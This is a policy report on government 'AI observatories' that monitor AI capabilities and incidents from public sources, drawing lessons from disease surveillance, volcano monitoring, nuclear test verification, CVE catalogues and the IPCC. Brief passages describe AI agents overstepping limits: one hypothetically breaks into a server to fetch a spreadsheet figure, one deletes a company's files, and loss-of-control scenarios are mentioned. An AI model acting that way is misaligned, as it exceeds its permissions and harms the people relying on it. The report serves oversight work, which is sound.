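# AI observatories: how governments can monitor AI capabilities and risks from public sources

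## What an AI observatory is and where the idea came from

An AI observatory is a public body that continuously tracks what artificial intelligence systems can do and what harm they cause, works mainly from information that anyone can lawfully obtain, and publishes what it finds. Its staff read research papers, company filings, news and social media posts, look at satellite images of data centres, and try out the models that developers release. Intelligence agencies use the term open-source intelligence (OSINT) for collecting and analysing such public sources to answer a decision-maker's question. The term is unrelated to open-source software.

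Few bodies of this kind exist, and the idea is recent. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, made an early and detailed case for one, which they called measurement and monitoring infrastructure. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, called for a global body, and Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, included an American one in a plan commissioned by the US State Department. Most organisations with "observatory" in their names follow AI legislation, AI ethics or the uptake of AI by business, and only a few look for capabilities that could help to cause a disaster.

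### The definition and its neighbours

Several kinds of organization do work that overlaps with an observatory's, so a government that has one of them may think it already has an observatory.

A regulator makes or applies binding rules, and can demand documents, impose fines or withhold licences. An observatory, as defined here, has none of these powers. If it finds that a model sold to the public writes working malware, it publishes the finding, and others decide whether the model stays on sale.

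An AI safety institute tests models, often before release and by agreement with their developers. Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the rise of these institutes to a "Bletchley effect", named after the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain's institute is now called the AI Security Institute. Agreements with developers can give testers privileged access to material that ordinary customers and readers can't see, such as unreleased models, internal logs and confidential reports. An observatory relies on public sources, so it gets less information and gets it later. But it doesn't need anyone's consent to gather that information, and developers can't make it agree to keep its findings secret in return for access.

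An incident register collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or acted against instructions. Whittlestone and Clark give the example of the AI Incident Database, which the industry-backed Partnership on AI launched in 2020. Such a register is one useful source for an observatory, but it records only past incidents, so it misses capabilities that nobody has yet misused.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the body with the most similar name, the AI Policy Observatory, usually known as OECD.AI. Mulgan and colleagues describe its focus as national AI policies and trends. It is a good place to start for an official who wants to know which countries have an AI strategy, but finding out whether a model that anybody can download can find flaws in hospital software requires another source.

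The word "continuously" in the definition separates monitoring from measurement. Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as measuring it over time. Their main example is facial recognition. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's Gender Shades project tested commercial vision systems and found that performance varied with a person's gender and skin type. A year later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large demographic disparities. Both were measurements; monitoring would mean repeating the tests on each new version as it went on sale, so that a minister could see whether the disparities were shrinking.

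A capability is something a system can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do in ordinary use. Suppose a tester tells an AI agent to break into a practice server, and it succeeds. The agent has shown a capability. If a company then asks the same agent to complete a spreadsheet, and it breaks into a server to fetch a missing figure, it has shown a propensity, or at least one instance of one. Testers can bring out a capability on request, but evidence of a propensity comes mainly from reports of what systems did when nobody was testing them. The early proposals hardly cover propensity. Whittlestone and Clark come closest when they include systems that behave in unintended ways in new environments among the sources of harm.

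Public sources include roughly anything available to a paying customer, and anything beyond that requires privileged access. Anyone can buy access to a released model and run a set of test questions through it, but only the developer and those it invites can do so a month before release.

### Three proposals

Whittlestone and Clark start from the problem that governments often respond to AI too late. Private firms had spread facial recognition widely, tools for faking video had multiplied, and recommendation systems were radicalising people in ways outsiders could not inspect, while officials lacked the information to scrutinise any of it. Governments learned about AI by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark judge too ad hoc and too slow. They concede that expert meetings may be the best tool where little is known, but add that without continuous monitoring it is hard to know which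 meetings to call. Governments use routine statistics to manage inflation and road traffic, but they had nothing systematic for AI.

The argument that such statistics are possible rests on how the field worked in 2021. Researchers posted their papers freely, so anyone could count them. For example, the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, had found that computer vision accounted for 31.7% of the AI papers posted on the field's main preprint server in 2020. Researchers in many subfields scored their systems on shared benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. The technologies causing problems at the time had been in research for well over a decade, long enough for an attentive government to prepare. And "scaling laws", the regular relationship between the resources used to train a system and its performance, gave a rough idea of how well systems that nobody had yet built would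 perform.

Whittlestone and Clark propose that governments monitor two things, the first being the capabilities and impacts of AI systems already in use. Officials would test commercially available systems on existing datasets for bias, robustness and "dual use" capabilities, which can serve harmful as well as useful ends. Where no adequate test existed, the government would pay for one. For example, it could fund a collection of recordings in regional accents to test how well speech recognition works for different speakers.

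The other is the development and deployment of new capabilities. The evidence consists of publication counts, benchmark scores and the inputs to research, such as the size of datasets, the amount of computation estimated from papers, and the implied cost of that computation. Inputs may sometimes give earlier warning than performance, presumably because a developer has to assemble them before there is a system to test. A government could also choose one domain and follow it closely. In security, the paper suggests watching public research and code on speaker recognition, on re-identifying pedestrians across cameras, and on software that attacks or defends other software without human direction. A jump in published work on attack might then prompt more spending on defence.

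They also propose comparing scores on related tests. ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, has harder variants, one made of unmodified photographs that systems tend to misclassify and another of cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects. If scores rise faster on the original than on the variants, systems are becoming more capable faster than they are becoming dependable. Some fields had no good measure at all. Amazon ran a yearly contest from 2015 to 2017 in which robots picked and stowed items on shelves. The authors understand that Amazon dropped it because the company was disappointed with the progress. They argue that governments have reason to fund such tests when a company loses interest.

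Because all this is a lot to build at once, Whittlestone and Clark recommend starting with pilot projects, each tied to a need that some part of government already has, and they list eight.

| What the government wants | Pilot project |
|---|---|
| To find and reduce harmful bias in models | Survey AI datasets for the people they leave out, and fund new data to fill the gaps |
| To know how competitive the national AI sector is | Analyse publications and technical results for strengths and weaknesses |
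| To understand progress in a domain that matters for policy | Hold competitions, for example to find vulnerabilities in widely used vision systems |
| To speed up commercial use | Fund better assessment methods in commercially important areas |
| To see how AI may change jobs | Track the deployment of AI for particular economic tasks |
| To stay aware of harm | Monitor concrete cases of harm at the national level |
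| To understand deployment sector by sector | Monitor adoption, for example by counting deployed systems |
| To know whom to regulate, and where to intervene | Monitor who controls talent, data, computing resources and the means to produce them |

Only three of the eight fit well in an AI observatory as defined here: the competitions, the cases of harm, and the control of inputs. The others serve fairness, industrial policy or labour policy. Those are worthwhile aims, but a small office that took on all eight would have little time left for dangerous capabilities.

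A footnote to the proposal limits governments to analysing what is commercially available. They would not seek information beyond what "a standard customer could expect to get", and the footnote expressly excludes access to companies' internal intellectual property. This restriction makes the scheme cheap and hard for industry to oppose, and keeps it close to the principle of working from public sources. Clark's affiliation on the paper is Anthropic, a company that builds AI systems. Even in 2021, the two authors did not think public information would suffice for every purpose. For some security-related monitoring, the paper allows for classified data and for companies sharing confidential information about emerging threats with government.

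They worry that a government might create a measurement office that has no connection to the right departments and produces figures that inform no decisions. To avoid this, they propose pilots, each with an identified customer inside government. The body could be as small as extra funding for teams that already do similar work, or as large as a new department. They also imagine a middle option, a central team that coordinates universities and agencies. If governments do nothing, they predict, companies will exploit the lack of scrutiny, surprised legislators will write hurried laws, and private interests will fund measurement schemes to suit themselves.

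Mulgan and colleagues began from a less comfortable observation. Where Whittlestone and Clark had stressed how much data the field gives away, the later authors, a group from University College London, MIT and several smaller research organisations, complained of a field founded on data about which the world knows very little, with much of the most important work deliberately secret. If they are right, counting papers and benchmark scores catches a shrinking part of what matters. They took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as their model, though they wanted something much faster. Their Global AI Observatory would have six areas of activity:

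1. A global database of incidents, with a standard format for reports, which would record a system's purpose and use and details of its training and evaluation. The authors' example is biological risk, where AI could help someone to create a dangerous pathogen.
2. A registry of crucial AI systems, selected by the number of people they affect, the hours people spend with them and the stakes of their effects. Ideally it would also set rules for giving outsiders access to models.
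3. A shared body of data and analysis on the basic facts of AI, among them spending, geography, key fields and uses.
4. Working groups on the effects of AI in areas such as labour markets, education, media and healthcare, which would gather evidence and make forecasts, and count benefits as well as harms.
5. Options for regulation and policy, including model laws that national governments could adapt.
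6. An annual report on the state of AI, with a rolling set of predictions and scenarios about technologies likely to go live within two or three years.

This list has no separate item for dangerous capabilities. They are covered by the incident database and by the authors' suggestion to draw on thousands of scientists and citizens to track "emergent capabilities". Most of the other items concern social and economic effects, and some go beyond observation. Setting the terms of access to models is closer to regulation, and drafting model laws is hard to reconcile with the authors' own advice that the body should concentrate on facts and leave prescription to governments. The body would also have used sources that aren't public. The authors suggested getting past the secrecy with whistleblowing methods similar to the incentives that the US government offers employees who report harmful or illegal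 conduct. Whistleblowers' reports are privileged information, and a body that invites them has to be able to protect the people who make them.

Harris and colleagues wrote their plan for the US government and concentrated on two catastrophic dangers. One is the use of AI as a weapon. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside human control and people can regain control only with great difficulty, if at all. Their company, Gladstone AI, worked on the plan for thirteen months and spoke with more than two hundred people in governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and the laboratories that build frontier models, which are the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The plan carries a notice that its views do not reflect those of the State Department.

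The AI Observatory is the first of the plan's interim measures, which the executive branch could take within one to three years. Harris and colleagues describe its functions in one line, saying it should monitor developments in advanced AI and make sure the government's view of the field is up to date and reliable. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, which draws on interviews with two of the plan's authors, describes a government centre for "AI threat evaluation, analysis, and information sharing". According to the essay *On the Gladstone Report*, Gladstone gave the detailed plan only to those who requested it. Neither the executive summary nor VentureBeat's account limits the observatory to public sources or requires it to publish anything, so an intelligence unit whose reports never left the government could fit both descriptions.

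The plan is more explicit about what belongs elsewhere. A separate line of effort covers contingency plans and a framework of "indications and warnings", the intelligence profession's term for agreed signs that an event is approaching. Licensing would fall to a new regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, which Congress would have to create. This fits the distinction between observing and regulating, but it also separates monitoring from the rules for raising an alarm, so the people responsible for each would have to agree on what to look for. The plan allows existing offices to absorb some of the new bodies' functions.

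A plan of this kind needs an observatory because nobody can set or revise its thresholds, at whatever level, without current knowledge of what developers are training and what the resulting models can do. Harris and colleagues base their safeguards on a "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the current state of the art. Their example regime aims to keep that time at 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, under worst-case assumptions. They expect regulators to choose their own thresholds and revise them. According to *On the Gladstone Report*, the detailed plan set its tiers by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Treatment became stricter at 10²³ operations and again at 10²⁴, and the plan treated models at 10²⁵ or above as too risky to develop. The essay objects that GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1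 × 10²⁵ operations, was already above the top threshold, and argues that a ban could not sensibly begin below 10²⁷.

### What exists under the name, or close to it

As far as is publicly known, none of the three proposals has led to an institution of the kind it described. There are other AI observatories, but they cover different subjects. OECD.AI, the best known, maintains a database of national AI policies and a monitor of AI incidents in the news. UNESCO's Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory publishes profiles of how ready countries are to adopt AI ethically. The German labour ministry set up an Observatory for AI in Work and Society. Obvia, a research network in Québec, studies the societal effects of AI and digital technology. The European Commission created AI Watch to follow the development, uptake and impact of AI in Europe. This list is not exhaustive, but these observatories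 focus on policy, ethics, employment and adoption, so a government could read everything they publish and still not learn that a new model had made some kind of attack easier.

An exception is the Loss of Control Observatory, which searches public reports for incidents of AI systems acting outside their instructions. Other organisations do part of this work without calling themselves observatories. Whittlestone and Clark cite the AI Index and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. They write that such efforts outside government lack a government's access to national data and may not last if they depend on one think tank or company.

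In the United States, the closest official effort to an AI observatory is a task in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, under which agencies gather intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argued that more warning would help US leaders plan their responses to foreign AI development. The plan, excerpted with comments in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI. Monitoring rivals' laboratories for that purpose may well detect dangerous capabilities, but it leaves out American models and serves readers inside the government.

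India has come closer to announcing an observatory of capabilities. Aryan (2026) reported on 27 July, in *AI capability watch centre on the cards to assess emerging risks*, that the central government was planning a centre to monitor the risks of frontier AI, strengthen governance and support safer adoption. Unnamed officials told Business Standard that the centre would probably open within six to twelve months, and that it would also identify experts in assessing the risks of advanced AI. The Technology and Policy Expert Committee proposed the centre. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology had set up this advisory body in April, with members from two Indian Institutes of Technology and from industry associations. As background, Aryan cites growing concern about models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had shown that they could breach older software.

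The watch centre would join institutions that match the distinctions above fairly well. The expert committee already advises on emerging AI capabilities, and an AI safety institute is to evaluate and test systems, according to New Kerala's summary of the government's white paper. Business Standard's *India's AI moment* lists an AI incidents database among the country's institutional projects. Continuous monitoring is still missing, which explains why a government with a safety institute might want another body.

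The centre remains a proposal, and the government has not publicly announced its opening. Officials estimate that it will open between January and July 2027, so its absence in late 2026 is little evidence of delay. The slow progress of India's safety institute is a reason for caution about that estimate. Carnegie Endowment was examining India's need for such an institute in August 2024, and the government's guidelines of November 2025 included one. A year after those guidelines, Mint's *AI governance* described efforts to bring the institute into operation, while officials in NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute* spoke of a safety institute as still under consideration.

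The government is considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models and would hold a public consultation first, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch*. Someone would then have to identify which models count as the most powerful and update the list as new ones appear. Legislation may give the watch centre this job before it has a building. Whether the centre would publish its findings or report only to the ministry remains open.

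## What older monitoring bodies show

Governments have monitored epidemics, eruptions and secret nuclear tests for decades, and people who want them to monitor AI have drawn on that experience unevenly. Mulgan and colleagues took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as their model. Whittlestone and Clark pointed to statistics on inflation and road traffic. *Keeping an eye on AI* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023), addressed to the British government, also cites inflation figures, along with the dashboards health officials used to follow COVID-19. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) looks to regulated industries. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, links a drug's effects across the population to individual doctors' observations, and can then change the warning label or remove the product.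 Transport safety boards investigate crashes, although their work has sharply reduced deaths only in high-income countries. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods from open-source intelligence and from cyber threat intelligence, which tracks hackers by the traces they leave.

Of the five precedents below, only the climate panel is taken directly from an AI proposal. This report adds the comparisons with news-based disease surveillance, volcano observatories, the nuclear test-ban network and software vulnerability catalogues, although disease surveillance is closely related to COVID-19 dashboards, and vulnerability catalogues to cyber threat intelligence. Inflation statistics are a better guide to publishing on a fixed timetable than to detecting unexpected developments, which is an observatory's main purpose.

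### Disease surveillance from news reports

The older monitoring body most like an AI observatory is the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), part of the Public Health Agency of Canada. It scans the world's media in nine languages for signs of outbreaks, chemical spills and radiation accidents. The idea dates from 1994, when television viewers around the world learned of pneumonic plague in Surat, India. Health Canada and the World Health Organization (WHO) began building a prototype in 1997.

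Public health officials monitor disease in two ways. Indicator-based surveillance collects structured data from known sources, such as weekly case counts from hospitals. It needs good data and can be slow, especially where health services are weak. Event-based surveillance collects reports, stories and rumours, and is faster but less reliable. An AI observatory would need both. It would track benchmark scores that appear on a regular schedule, much as health officials track hospital counts, and it would collect unverified reports that need checking, such as a programmer's post about an AI agent that deleted a company's files.

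An independent panel examined GPHIN after the COVID-19 pandemic began, and its findings appear in the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021). Software collects the articles, removes duplicates, sorts and translates them, and scores each for relevance. Analysts then read what remains. The panel's figures, with those from its *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021), show how steeply the material narrows:

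| Stage | Volume |
|---|---|
| Articles that the software collects | About 7,000 a day |
| Articles that analysts review | About 3,500 a day |
| Records that go into the subscribers' database | 1,000 to 1,500 a day |
| Articles in the Daily Report to Canadian officials | 5 to 10 a day |
| Alerts to subscribers in Canada and abroad | 21 to 90 in most years of the 2010s |

The work cost about C$2.7 million in financial year 2020–21 and occupied the equivalent of twelve full-time staff. Using public sources also cost money, as one commercial news service supplied 84% of the input at C$1.8 million every two years.

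A GPHIN alert is an email with a link to a single article about an event outside Canada. In November 2020, 982 people received these alerts, more than half of them abroad. Analysts decide whether to propose an alert using criteria adapted from the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs how states report dangerous outbreaks. They also consider the source's credibility and the size of the affected population, but they only partly verify the story. The panel pointed out that GPHIN's alerts are signals under WHO's guidance, which reserves the word "alert" for an event that somebody has verified, assessed for risk and judged to need a response.

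The staff who gather reports rely on others to check them. *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1* describes how WHO's Western Pacific office handled rumours of bird flu. One officer gathered rumours from news sites, email discussions and GPHIN, and emailed or telephoned the WHO office in the country concerned. That office asked the national health authorities, who had to show WHO that they had investigated properly. WHO sometimes helped by testing samples or shipping them to a laboratory. Revised health regulations, in force since 2007, gave WHO formal authority to question governments based on unofficial reports, which it was already doing in practice.

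Other systems overlap with Canada's GPHIN. A non-profit society of infectious disease specialists launched ProMED in 1994. Its volunteers in 32 countries read media reports without algorithms and send what they judge important to nearly 80,000 subscribers. WHO's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, which began in 2017, pools material from many systems, and about a fifth of its input in 2021 came from GPHIN. According to WAM's *WHO Pandemic Hub sets ambitious goal to detect new outbreaks* (2026), more than 125 member states now use it, and WHO wants every country to be able to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours by 2030. The panel thought the overlap was useful because one system may pick up a signal that another misses.

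Some evidence suggests that the method finds real outbreaks early. *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Keller, Blench and colleagues, 2009) reports that WHO verified 578 outbreaks between July 1998 and August 2001, and that GPHIN was the first to pick up 56% of them. This is impressive for a prototype that read only English and French. But people who built and ran the system helped write the paper, and the figure covers only outbreaks that turned out to be real, so it doesn't measure how many false signals the analysts sent along with the true ones.

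#### SARS: an early signal and a reassuring answer

GPHIN's most famous success was less clear-cut than it is usually described. On 27 November 2002 it picked up reports of an unusual respiratory illness in Guangdong, in southern China, where the disease later named SARS was beginning to spread. According to *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (Heymann and Rodier, 2004), written by two WHO officials, the reports spoke of influenza, and an American surveillance system had noticed similar ones. WHO put its influenza network on alert and asked the Chinese authorities for information on 5 and 11 December. They sent a detailed reply on 12 December, which WHO found reassuring. Chinese laboratories had examined 23 samples of influenza virus, all but one were the ordinary type B, and the number of cases was normal for the season.

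Later investigation suggested that Guangdong had simultaneous outbreaks of influenza and SARS, with the SARS cases in small clusters that seemed unrelated. So the Chinese answer may have been accurate about influenza. On 10 February 2003, WHO's Beijing office received an email about an infectious disease that had reportedly killed more than a hundred people. The next day, the Chinese health ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths. WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March, 105 days after the Canadian signal.

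*Potential Maternal and Infant Outcomes from Coronavirus 2019-nCoV (SARS-CoV-2) Infecting Pregnant Women* instead attributes the delay to a failure to translate the Chinese-language reports. That is plausible for a prototype whose analysts translated foreign articles by hand, but it can't be the whole explanation, because according to Heymann and Rodier, WHO knew enough to write to Beijing within about a week. The weak point was verification, because WHO depended on the affected government for an answer, and WHO's suspicion of influenza shaped both the question and the reply. An observatory that asks a developer whether a strange episode was a known bug runs the same risk, because the developer may truthfully confirm the bug while a second problem goes unexamined.

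#### COVID-19: detection without an alert

Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) issued 887 alerts in 2009, the year of the H1N1 influenza pandemic, and 198 in 2013, when another strain appeared in China. It issued between 21 and 61 a year from 2015 to 2018, and only one in 2019, about an Ebola-like illness in Uganda. *Pandemic Preparedness, Surveillance, and Border Control Measures* (2021), by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, traces the decline to 2018, when the Public Health Agency of Canada began to require senior management to approve each alert. Officials told the auditors that the change was meant to ensure that managers knew about emerging issues and could respond. Nobody told subscribers about the change, so a health official in another country who received no alerts in 2019 couldn't tell whether there was little to report or GPHIN had just stopped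 reporting it.

According to the panel's interim report, someone had evidently directed that the alerts be paused, but the panel found no document recording who had requested this, when or why. Some senior leaders had worried that foreign readers would mistake an alert for the Canadian government's official position. Some managers who oversaw the network couldn't say what its alerts were for. Written procedures for issuing them took effect only in autumn 2020.

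GPHIN's detection worked. At 10:30 p.m. on 30 December 2019, its analyst on duty found a report of a pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan. GPHIN included it in the next morning's Daily Report and issued a special report on 1 January, after which the agency's president informed the health minister's office and other departments. ProMED and BlueDot, another monitoring service, noticed the outbreak on the same day as GPHIN. GPHIN's analysts later searched the previous months of data for anything they had overlooked and found nothing, and the panel saw no evidence that the network could have detected the virus earlier.

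But GPHIN never issued an alert. The auditor general told a committee of the House of Commons of Canada (2021) that this went against the network's own criteria. Agency officials replied that international sources had already spread the news by the end of December, and confirmed that the analysts hadn't proposed an alert. The officials had a point, because ProMED's subscribers already knew. But the Daily Report goes only to Canadians, and alerts were the only regular bulletin that the network's 500 or so foreign subscribers got from it. It is reasonable to suspect that the analysts had given up proposing alerts, since the number of alerts fell from several dozen a year to one, but the auditors don't show this.

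There was another failure after the warning had reached senior officials. The agency prepared five rapid risk assessments between January and mid-March 2020, and all except the last, dated 16 March, rated the impact of the virus as low. Staff used a method that was still being piloted and that assessed an outbreak at a single moment, not its potential to become a pandemic. The agency's plans required a forward-looking assessment, but nobody wrote one. GPHIN was one of the agency's 82 surveillance systems, and the panel found it poorly connected to the people who assessed risk. A minister's office could similarly read an AI observatory's warning within two days while the official risk rating stayed low for eleven weeks.

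### Volcano observatories

The volcano observatories of the US Geological Survey (USGS) measure the hazard themselves, with instruments that record earthquakes, swelling of the ground, gas and heat. According to USGS, scientists at each observatory combine these data with what they know about the volcano and set one of four alert levels. USGS introduced the levels in 2006. According to Big Island Video News' *Volcano Alert Level, Aviation Color Code Explained* (2022), USGS chose words that the weather service was using for storms and floods, so that emergency managers wouldn't have to learn a new vocabulary. The definitions below follow Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcano alert-levels characterize conditions at U.S. volcanoes*.

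| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NORMAL | The volcano is in its usual state and not erupting |
| ADVISORY | Unrest is above the known background level, or activity has fallen from a higher level and may increase again |
| WATCH | Unrest is increasing and an eruption is more likely, at an uncertain time; or an eruption is under way but poses limited hazards |
| WARNING | A hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected |

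These levels are for people on the ground. Pilots get a separate colour code, from green to red, because lava that threatens a village may produce little of the ash that stops a jet engine. The two usually rise and fall together, but USGS allows them to differ. USGS describes the activity in a notice with each change, and civil authorities decide whether to close a road or evacuate a town.

The alert levels describe a volcano's present state and are not a countdown to an eruption. In late November 2022, Kīlauea in Hawaii was erupting but stood at WATCH because its lava posed limited danger. Neighbouring Mauna Loa was at ADVISORY. When it began to erupt late on 27 November, the observatory raised its level straight to WARNING, skipping WATCH.

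Mount Spurr, near Anchorage, is an example of warning signs that did not lead to an eruption. In October 2024 the Alaska Volcano Observatory raised it to ADVISORY after a subtle increase in the rate and size of earthquakes. The observatory added that it saw no sign of an imminent eruption and that this type of unrest often fades away. In its *Spurr Information Statement April 17, 2025* (2025), the observatory judged an eruption less likely than in March. It also disclosed that it was less certain of the outcome because bad weather had prevented gas measurements by aircraft since 21 March and clouds were probably hiding the volcano's gas from satellites. By 28 May, according to the Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Information Statement* (2025), the magma had stalled. The observatory still thought an explosive eruption was possible and expected that further changes might give days to weeks of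 warning. In August the Alaska Volcano Observatory (2025) returned the volcano to NORMAL.

The observatory had said from the beginning that an eruption might never come, so it would be harsh to call this a false alarm, though a mayor who had spent money on ash masks might disagree. Publishing its reasons, its doubts and the gaps in its data as it went along protected the observatory, because anyone could see that the estimate had changed with the evidence.

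The same observatory has also counted the eruptions it failed to forecast. *Alaska Volcano Observatory alert and forecasting timeliness* (Cameron, Prejean and colleagues, 2018) covers 53 eruptions at 20 volcanoes between 1989 and 2017, and counts a forecast as successful only if the observatory issued a formal warning before the eruption began. Only 21 of the eruptions occurred at volcanoes with working local networks of seismometers. Even with instruments in place, the observatory did worse at volcanoes that erupt often, have magma rich in iron and magnesium, and generally produce smaller eruptions. One eruption it failed to forecast was the July 2008 explosion of Okmok, in the Aleutian Islands, which followed a few hours of small earthquakes.

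Cameron and colleagues conclude that monitoring should be tailored to each volcano, and that the difficult ones probably need sensors closer to the vent. An AI observatory should likewise expect that an indicator that gives months of warning about one danger, such as automated hacking, may give none about another.

### The nuclear test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it. Even so, the organisation that would verify compliance with it already runs most of the planned network of 337 facilities at fixed sites around the world. Seismometers detect shocks in the ground, underwater microphones detect explosions at sea, and infrasound sensors detect very low sounds in the air. Other stations, supported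 by laboratories, sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which publishes lists of events in stages. Computers match signals from different stations and issue a first automatic list within a couple of hours, followed by further automatic lists as slower data arrive. Analysts then review the events by hand, discarding false ones, correcting locations and adding events that the software missed. The centre publishes the results days later as the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Readers always know which product they are using, and so how far to trust it. The centre also screens out events with the characteristics of ordinary earthquakes, such as great depth.

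Member states receive the data and the bulletins. The centre can report a shallow, explosion-like event of a given magnitude at given coordinates, but the treaty leaves governments to make the final judgement about whether it was a nuclear test and who conducted it. Technical staff therefore do not have to accuse a member of violating the treaty, and states that distrust each other can pay for the same instruments.

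North Korea's test of 12 February 2013 shows both the monitoring network at its best and how slow it can be. Seismic stations registered the explosion at once, but seismic waves can't prove that an explosion was nuclear. No station detected radioactive gas from the test until 55 days later, when one at Takasaki in Japan, about a thousand kilometres away, found two forms of radioactive xenon in proportions that fitted a nuclear explosion on the day of the test. The network found no such gas after North Korea's 2009 test.

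Like the treaty network, an AI observatory could easily label automatic findings as automatic until a person has reviewed them, and describe a technical event without saying who was responsible. But the network isn't a model for working from public sources, because its owners designed the stations, chose their locations and control who gets the data.

### Software vulnerability catalogues

Computer security has an agreed way to name problems, which AI still lacks. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has assigned an identifier to each publicly known software flaw, so that different organisations can be sure they are discussing the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit company, runs the programme with US government funding. A researcher who finds a flaw applies to one of several hundred numbering authorities, often the company that makes the software. If the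 authority decides that the flaw qualifies, it assigns an identifier and publishes a short record that anyone can read.

A CVE record may contain little more than a description. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes each record and adds a severity score from 0 to 10, the type of flaw, and a machine-readable list of affected products. Companies' scanning tools use these entries to identify computers that need attention.

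Attackers never use most software flaws, even severe ones. In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency therefore started a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. To be listed, a flaw must have a CVE number, reliable evidence that somebody has used it in an attack, and a clear remedy, such as a patch. Published code that shows how an attack would work isn't enough. Civilian agencies of the federal government have to fix each listed flaw by a set date. The difference between the full catalogue and this list is similar to the difference in AI between a capability, such as being able to write malware, and an incident, such as somebody using a model's malware to attack a bank.

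The system's best-known failure was a staffing problem. In February 2024 NIST sharply reduced its analysis of new records, and a backlog of many thousands formed within months. The CVE programme kept publishing, so the flaws still had names, but scanning tools that depended on NIST's product data could miss them. NIST hired a contractor and by November 2024 had dealt with every backlogged flaw on the exploited list. But researchers and companies published about 40,000 new records in 2024, up from about 29,000 the year before, and in March 2025 NIST said the backlog was still growing even though it had regained its old speed. The following month, the contract for the CVE programme itself came within a day of expiring before the government extended it.

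A catalogue of AI incidents or dangerous capabilities would face the same problem, since anyone can submit a report in minutes but an analyst may need hours to check it. The American experience suggests making identifiers easy to issue and deciding in advance which entries will get an analyst's time. NIST used the list of exploited vulnerabilities to decide. An observatory without a comparable rule would probably handle reports in order of arrival or by how much press coverage they received.

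### The climate panel

Mulgan and colleagues chose the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their model. The IPCC, which two United Nations bodies founded in 1988, recruits scientists to read the published literature and judge what it shows as a whole. It does no monitoring or research of its own, and relies on measurements taken by weather services, space agencies and laboratories. For the first volume of its sixth assessment, 234 authors cited about 14,000 publications and addressed more than 78,000 reviewer comments.

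At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), authors draft a chapter, outside experts comment on it, and experts and governments comment on the next version. The authors state their confidence in the main conclusions using terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The procedure is laborious and lets oil exporters bargain over the wording, but afterwards no government can easily dismiss the report as the work of other countries' scientists.

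Several rounds of review failed to remove an error from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 assessment, which included the false claim that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim came from a report by an environmental charity, which relied on a magazine article. One person could have found the problem by checking the citation. Reviewers had questioned the claim, but the authors hadn't properly dealt with their comments. The panel admitted the error in January 2010, and an outside review that year recommended stronger editing and clearer rules on sources that hadn't gone through scientific review.

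The larger problem with applying the IPCC's model to AI is its slow timetable. The IPCC published its volume on the physical science in 2013 and then in 2021, and the later one considered only literature that journals had accepted by the end of January 2021. An AI panel on the same timetable that reported in 2018 could not have covered ChatGPT, released in 2022, until 2026. Mulgan and colleagues knew this and wanted an annual report and rolling forecasts. The International AI Safety Report, which an international group of experts first published in full in January 2025, already does a similar job to the IPCC's on a faster schedule. Even a yearly assessment needs someone to take measurements between reports. Climate scientists had recorded temperatures and carbon dioxide levels for decades before the IPCC existed to assess them.

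### Where the comparisons break

AI has no settled measure like those that older monitoring bodies rely on. Seismometers in Alaska and Kazakhstan record the same motion in the same units, and a laboratory can establish whether a patient has SARS. Benchmark scores are the obvious candidate for AI, but the Ada Lovelace Institute cites the European Commission's AI Watch, which tried to monitor the field and found that policymakers can't tell from such metrics alone what systems can do now or will do later. A score doesn't show how a system got its answers. If the test questions were in its training data, it may have scored well from memory and may fail on slightly different questions.

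An AI system's capabilities can also change after its release. Stein and colleagues note that people can extend them in unpredictable ways by connecting the system to other tools. A model that couldn't carry out a cyberattack in March may manage one in June because somebody has written better software around it, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Developers' spending on computation is easier to quantify, and the number of arithmetic operations used in training is as close to a physical quantity as any measure available. But it measures what went into a system, and inferring capabilities from it is like guessing the size of an eruption from the volume of magma.

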